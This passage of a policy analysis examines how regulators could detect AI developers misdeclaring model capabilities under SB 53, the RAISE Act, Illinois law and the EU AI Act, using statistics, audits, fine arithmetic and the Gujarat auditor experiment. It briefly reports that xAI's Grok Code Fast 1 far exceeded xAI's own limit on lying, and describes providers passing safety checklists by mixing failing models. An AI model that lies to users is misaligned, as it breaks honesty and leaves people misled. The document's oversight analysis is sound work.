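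For AI, suppose there are ten threshold determinations before a law introduces fines and ten after it. A fall from eight below the threshold to two would be statistically significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level. A fall from seven to three would not, because chance alone would produce a fall at least that large about 9% of the time. Models would also become more capable between the two periods, so more of them would cross the threshold anyway. To account for this, the analyst would need to compare the change with the change among developers the law does not cover.

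Combining results from several thresholds also helps. If separate tests at three thresholds each gave a p-value of 0.10, none would be convincing alone. Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values, gives a combined p-value of about 0.03. This assumes the tests are independent, which is doubtful when the same few companies supply the data for each.

### Predictions made before a release

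An analyst who tests for enough patterns will find a suspicious one. Twelve developers form 66 pairs, and even if all were honest, about three pairs would fail a test at the 5% level. Twenty independent tests at that level have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

The usual remedy is to make each test stricter, but with a small sample this leaves the tests with very little power. Dividing the 5% risk among twenty tests leaves 0.25% for each. In the example with ten models, all ten would have to fall below the threshold, and the test's power would drop from 15% to under 3%. Imhof and colleagues emphasised their uncorrected results because of this loss of power, as they wanted to know how well the tests could detect collusion.

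Criminal courts have met a similar problem when a surprising number of patients die in the care of one nurse or doctor. Britain's Royal Statistical Society has major concerns about using such clusters as evidence in criminal investigations. Green, Gill and colleagues point out in *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (2022) that investigators in most murder cases know somebody killed the victim and have to find out who. In these cases, they must also establish whether anyone killed the patients. An odd run of low capability declarations likewise leaves open whether anyone gamed the classification and, if so, who. If an analyst picks out a developer because its record looks odd, testing the same record again adds no new evidence.

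The alternative is to publish a prediction before the next release. For example, the analyst could commit to flagging any model that completes the UK institute's simulated network attack in at least half of its attempts and that its developer declares below High. The analyst would also set in advance how many releases to follow and how many flags would justify an investigation.

With the earlier error rates, an honest developer would have less than a 1% chance of getting three or more flags in five releases, while a developer that misclassified would have a 68% chance. Someone who initially put the probability of misclassification at 20% could raise it to about 95% after such a result. These figures assume that the five releases are independent, though an honest developer with an unusual but reasonable reading of its framework could trigger the flag every time.

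### Few developers and many vendors

The EU's register of AI systems should have the opposite problem. Once the high-risk rules apply to the listed uses in December 2027, it may contain entries from many vendors, but most will probably have only a few products each. A large register could therefore provide much more evidence about groups of vendors than about any single vendor. Chang and colleagues' ranking method needs many decisions from each firm, and a vendor with two recruitment tools would provide very few.

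An analyst could compare vendors that already have a certified quality management system with vendors that would have to build one. The second group would save more by claiming an Article 6(3) exemption. If 30% of the first group and 40% of the second claimed one, the analyst would need about 280 vendors in each group to detect the difference with 80% power. That might be feasible for recruitment software, but not for frontier models. The analyst would still have to check whether the two groups sell similar products.

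| Method | Frontier developers | Vendors in the EU register |
|---|---|---|
| Looking for clusters below a threshold | Weak, unless nearly every model moves | Unsuitable, because the register records categories rather than numbers |
| Ranking firms on like cases | Weak, because few models are comparable | Suitable for groups of vendors, or for vendors with many products |
| Asking several firms to rate the same system | Suitable, since every developer can take part | Suitable for a sample of vendors |
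| Independent measurement | Suitable for each important model | Suitable for a random sample |
| Searching for missing declarations | Suitable, since officials can ask every company | Suitable for estimating a total |
| Following one firm and registering predictions | Suitable, though slow | Mainly useful for vendors that register many products |

More entries would reduce the role of chance but not the need for assumptions. The limit that Bertanha and Moreira proved for bunching tests holds for samples of any size, although they stress that valid tests are possible if the analyst restricts in advance how sharply the honest distribution can change. Similarly, it would help if researchers published, before the register opens, how many exemptions they expect for each kind of product and how large a difference they would consider suspicious.

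## Using the signals to decide whom to audit

A cluster of declarations below a threshold, or a gap between a declared figure and an outside estimate, gives an authority a reason to look more closely at a developer. Neither can justify a fine, because honest developers sometimes produce the same patterns. Most of the evidence that would show whether a developer gamed its classification is in the developer's own files, so an authority can save a lot of money by asking for those files before it tests anything.

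### From a flag to a finding

The work has four stages:

1. Screen. Apply the same tests to every declaration, with cut-offs fixed beforehand, and flag those that fail.
2. Request documents. Ask each flagged developer for the records behind its declaration.
3. Re-test. If the records leave doubt, have someone independent measure the same version of the system.
4. Decide. Establish whether the declaration was wrong and, as a separate question, whether the developer knew.

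Documents can separate explanations that look identical from outside.

| Explanation | Record that would support it | What the authority could do |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | Test results or specifications that put the system clearly in the declared category | Close the case |
| Honest disagreement | A memo weighing both readings of the rule, written before the developer had its results | Clarify the rule and require a correction if the reading was wrong |
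| Genuine adjustment | Training logs or design changes that match the declared value | Close the case |
| Misreporting | Internal figures that differ from the declared ones | Seek a penalty, where a law requires the declaration |
| A change in the threshold | Dated versions of the framework, with reasons | Classify the system under both versions |

Re-testing sometimes adds little. In their 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council made an AI component's "safety function" depend on the purpose the provider determines. An inspector could test the component for weeks without learning that purpose, but might find it within a day by reading design notes and sales material.

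Employees can supply documents that a company would withhold. California protects staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a violation to the attorney general. Both California and Illinois, which passed a similar law in 2026, let such staff use a state hotline, while New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An employee's tip can show what managers believed when they chose a category, which can't be determined from statistical patterns alone.

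Suppose vendors register 1,000 exemptions from the EU's high-risk rules, and 100 of them are wrong. The screen flags 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones. The document request then clears 80% of the flagged exemptions that are correct and 10% of those that are wrong.

| Stage | Wrong exemptions remaining | Correct exemptions remaining | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register | 100 | 900 | 10% |
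| After the screen | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| After the document request | 54 | 18 | 75% |

The authority now has to re-test 72 products instead of 1,000, and three in four of them will turn out to be misclassified. But it has missed 46 wrong exemptions, 40 because the screen didn't flag them and six because the vendors had convincing paperwork.

### Why some audits should be random

If the authority audits only flagged vendors, it won't know about those 46. It will have found 54 wrong exemptions among the 150 it flagged, or 36%, which is far above the true rate of 10%. If it divides the 54 by all 1,000 exemptions instead, it gets 5.4%, which is too low.

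Auditing a random sample of the 850 unflagged exemptions would provide most of the missing information. If the authority audited 100 of them and found five wrong, it could estimate that about 43 of the 850 were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14 to 96. This estimate is imprecise, but it would show that the screen was missing a substantial number of wrong exemptions. The authority should also re-test a few products whose documents looked convincing.

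Vendors will also learn how the screen works. If it flags recruitment tools whose advertising promises to find the best candidate, vendors will rewrite the advertising. The number of flags will then fall, and an authority with no random audits couldn't tell whether vendors were classifying their products more accurately or only describing them more carefully. Random audits can still catch a vendor that has learned to avoid every flag. They also produce confirmed cases of both correct and incorrect classification, which an authority could use to measure the screen's false-positive rate.

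Most random audits, however, examine honest vendors. In the example, 100 random audits find about five wrong exemptions, while 72 targeted re-tests find 54. An authority that wants to correct as many declarations as possible should spend most of its budget on flagged cases and a smaller share on random audits.

With only a dozen frontier developers, an authority can audit every company each year and choose at random which results to re-test. Suppose a developer reports 30 dangerous-capability results in a year, and the auditor re-tests six of them, chosen at random and without notice. If the developer falsified five results, the auditor has a 70% chance of re-testing at least one of those five. If it falsified only one, the chance is 20%.

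### When misdeclaring pays

For a developer that cares only about money, misdeclaring pays if

gain > probability of detection × penalty

Suppose a false declaration earns a developer an extra $50 million by letting it release a model early, and the fine is $1 million. Even if detection is certain, the developer comes out $49 million ahead. With a one-in-five chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $250 million to remove the incentive.

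In California, the maximum fine for one violation is $1 million. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for it, and only large frontier developers can be fined. A smaller frontier developer that makes a false statement about catastrophic risk breaks the same law but faces no fine under it. New York's limits are in *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* and take effect on 1 January 2027. For the EU, the table gives the AI Act's limit for providers of general-purpose models.

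| Law | Maximum fine | Would it deter a $50 million gain? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Only with more than 50 violations, all certain to be detected |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Only with at least 18 violations, all certain to be detected |
| EU, AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, for a company with $20 billion in turnover, if the chance of detection is above about 8% |

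The EU figure is the maximum fine, and the Commission may impose much less. If it fined the company in the table a tenth of that amount ($60 million), the chance of detection would have to exceed 83%.

Legislators in both American states had considered heavier fines. The maximum under SB 53 was $10 million until amendments reduced it, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York also cut its limits, which had been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. Under those earlier limits, three violations could have cost a developer $70 million, enough to outweigh the gain in the example if detection was likely enough. An earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, tied the fine to the cost of computing. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* gives its limits as 10%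 of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that cost $500 million to train, the first fine could have reached $50 million.

Gallagher argues that $1 million does little to deter a company like OpenAI, which investors valued at $730 billion. It is more relevant to compare the $1 million with what a company gains from one false declaration. A huge company might gain very little from misclassifying a minor product, and a small one might gain a great deal from an early launch.

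Besides being fined, a developer that is caught may lose customers or staff, and the European Commission can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. But even if the order took away the whole $50 million and the developer also paid a $1 million fine, misdeclaring would still be profitable on average whenever the chance of detection was below 98%, because a developer that escaped detection would keep all the money.

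### Rules that only compliant providers can afford

A regulator can also make providers risk money in advance. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies rules under which a provider pays a fee to enter a market and then earns an amount that depends on how its model behaves in tests. The aim is for non-compliant providers to expect a loss and stay out, and for compliant ones to expect a profit. The regulator doesn't need to see inside the model.

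In the simplest version, a provider earns a fixed amount if its model passes. A provider with a failing model has no reason to enter as long as

chance of passing by luck × earnings from passing ≤ entry fee

With earnings of $50 million and a fee of $1 million, the test would have to pass noncompliant models at most 2% of the time to keep their providers away. Compliant models would have to pass more often than that, or their providers would stay away too.

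Singh and colleagues prove that such a rule can sort providers perfectly only if every random mixture of failing behaviours also fails, which means the set of failing behaviours is convex. The set must also be closed, a technical condition that concerns borderline cases. Suppose a model may answer at most 5% of dangerous biology questions and at most 5% of dangerous hacking questions. Model A answers 8% of the biology questions and none of the hacking ones. Model B does the reverse, so both fail. A provider that sends each question to A or B with equal probability answers 4% of each kind and passes, although it has improved neither model.

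The regulator can't solve this by adjusting the payments, because the mixture earns, on average, the midpoint between what A and B would earn. If neither A nor B can recover the fee, the mixture can't either, so the rule shuts out a provider that meets both limits. If the mixture is profitable, at least one of the failing models is too.

Checklists usually have this flaw, because a provider fails by missing any single item. Rules about the group for whom a model works worst have it too. One remedy is to treat the mixtures as failing too, but this rejects some compliant providers. Another is to replace the checklist with a single average. With a limit of 3% across both kinds of question, A, B and the mixture would all fail, since each averages 4%. But a model that answered 5.9% of the biology questions and no hacking questions would pass, although it breaks the original biology limit.

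In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, a provider could mix three forbidden patterns of behaviour. A regulator that checked only for those three patterns granted it a profitable licence, while one that also checked for mixtures did not.

The theorem assumes that providers know how their models behave and care only about expected profit. Neither the EU nor any American state sells entry to the AI market in this way. Still, safety frameworks usually list several dangers, each with its own threshold, so they resemble the checklists that the theorem shows to be a problem. A regulator that wants to attach payments or penalties to test results would do better to check first whether a developer could pass by combining systems that fail.

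### How auditors in Gujarat learned to report the truth

The arithmetic so far depends on auditors reporting the false declarations they find. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors often did not report what they should have found. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a way to change this in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Since 1996, Gujarat's most polluting factories had been required to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while proper sampling and laboratory work would have cost about 40,000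 rupees at a textile factory, the most common kind in the study. At that price, some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose about half of the plants at random for a new system with four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
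- A central fund paid every auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Auditors knew the odds but not which plants the engineers would visit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

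Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced back-checks at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% did. Of the auditors' readings, 73% fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the back-check readings.

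The cluster alone had three possible explanations. Auditors might have made up the figures, plants might have cleaned up just enough to comply, or the regulator might have set the limit where plants could easily meet it. If either of the last two had been true, the back-checks would also have clustered below the limit. They did not, which was evidence that auditors had reported false figures.

Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was not. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so hiring more honest auditors does not fully explain the improvement. The improvement was incomplete, since 39% of the auditors' particulate readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

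The plants then cut their average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong, puts the fall at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, mainly in water pollution. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The regulator's penalties probably explain this pattern, because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. Fewer than one in ten violations just above the limit led to a closure warning or a disconnection from water or power, compared with more than seven in ten when pollution exceeded ten times the limit.

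Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests the bonus mattered, but they had no comparison group for that step. They did not choose all the back-checked plants under the old system at random. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the estimated fall in emissions. When the researchers cap the most extreme readings, the fall shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Two years may be too short to show whether plants would eventually learn to win over the engineers as well.

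Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Software now picks each plant's auditor, so neither the plant nor an official can influence the choice, and plants pay a fixed price.

### Who will audit AI developers

The first American law to require audits of frontier AI developers has developers hire and pay their own auditors, the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The governor of Illinois signed the law on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that from 1 January 2028, each large developer must retain an independent auditor every year to assess its compliance with the law and its internal controls.

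Illinois does limit the conflict of interest. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the auditor may have no other financial interest in the developer, and the fee can't depend on the result. That stops a developer from paying for a favourable report, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. The problem could be worse than in Gujarat because an auditor of frontier developers would have only a few possible clients. Duflo and colleagues point out that a concentrated market can also make auditors more careful of their reputations, though they doubt that reputation is enough without public oversight.

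The developer must publish a summary and a redacted audit report, and send both to the state within 30 days, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. It must also keep the unredacted report for as long as it deploys a model and for five years afterward, but DLA Piper (2026) found no provision that gives a state body an explicit right to that version. If officials can't obtain it, they will have trouble checking the auditor's work.

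California and New York require no audits. Large developers there must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls a self-described policy commitment. An earlier draft of SB 53 included audits but delayed them until 2030 to give an auditing industry time to grow, according to another analysis by the California State Assembly.

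The EU's AI Office comes closest to the reformed system in Gujarat. It can demand documents and access to a general-purpose model, and appoint independent experts to evaluate the model, so the developer doesn't choose the examiner. But the AI Act provides for these evaluations mainly when the documents leave a question open or when there is concern about a systemic risk, which suits targeted audits better than random ones.

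An American state could also adopt other measures from the Gujarat experiment. Developers could pay a fixed fee into a public fund, and the state could assign each of them an auditor from a certified list. Changing auditors every year would waste the time they spend learning a company's systems, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for such cases. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the auditor's tests and calculations of compute.

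Back-checks would work less well for judgements than for measurements. Two teams with the same equipment should get similar readings from a chimney, but they may honestly disagree about whether a model gives "meaningful" help with a weapon. A bonus for matching the second team could then reward auditors for guessing its opinion, so the bonus should cover only results that another team can reproduce.

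Even an honest auditor may not change what developers do. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their electricity. Where the worst a developer faces is a $1 million fine, the main benefit of an honest audit may be better information.

### Auditing against self-written standards

Even an independent audit can prove little if the company wrote the standard. Gallagher raises this objection to relying on audits alone, and points to accounting as a better model. American companies hire their own financial auditors, but a non-profit board writes the accounting rules, and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gallagher also cites a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark under which the government would set the outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how to achieve them.

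The objection is strongest for vague or missing commitments. An auditor could not have faulted Anthropic for failing to apply a research threshold that the company had removed. When a rule is ambiguous, as OpenAI said its misalignment safeguards were, the auditor has to choose an interpretation, and no independent body exists to settle disputes over that choice before a release. But audits against a company's own rules can catch clear breaches. An auditor with the power to delay a release could have stopped xAI from launching Grok Code Fast 1, which far exceeded xAI's limit on lying.

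The usual reply is that technical standards fixed by law would soon be out of date. Astra's perfect score on a public cyber test supports this. If a law had made that test the official measure in 2025, regulators could not have used it a year later to distinguish Astra from a more capable model.

Rules about what evidence developers must keep would go out of date more slowly than rules based on test scores. A law could require developers to write down their tests and limits before testing, keep the result of every run, including abandoned ones, and date each decision about whether a model meets a threshold. It could also require a developer that changes a threshold to classify its current models under the old definition. An auditor could check all of this without deciding how dangerous a model is allowed to be, and the same records would help an authority work out why a developer chose its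 category.
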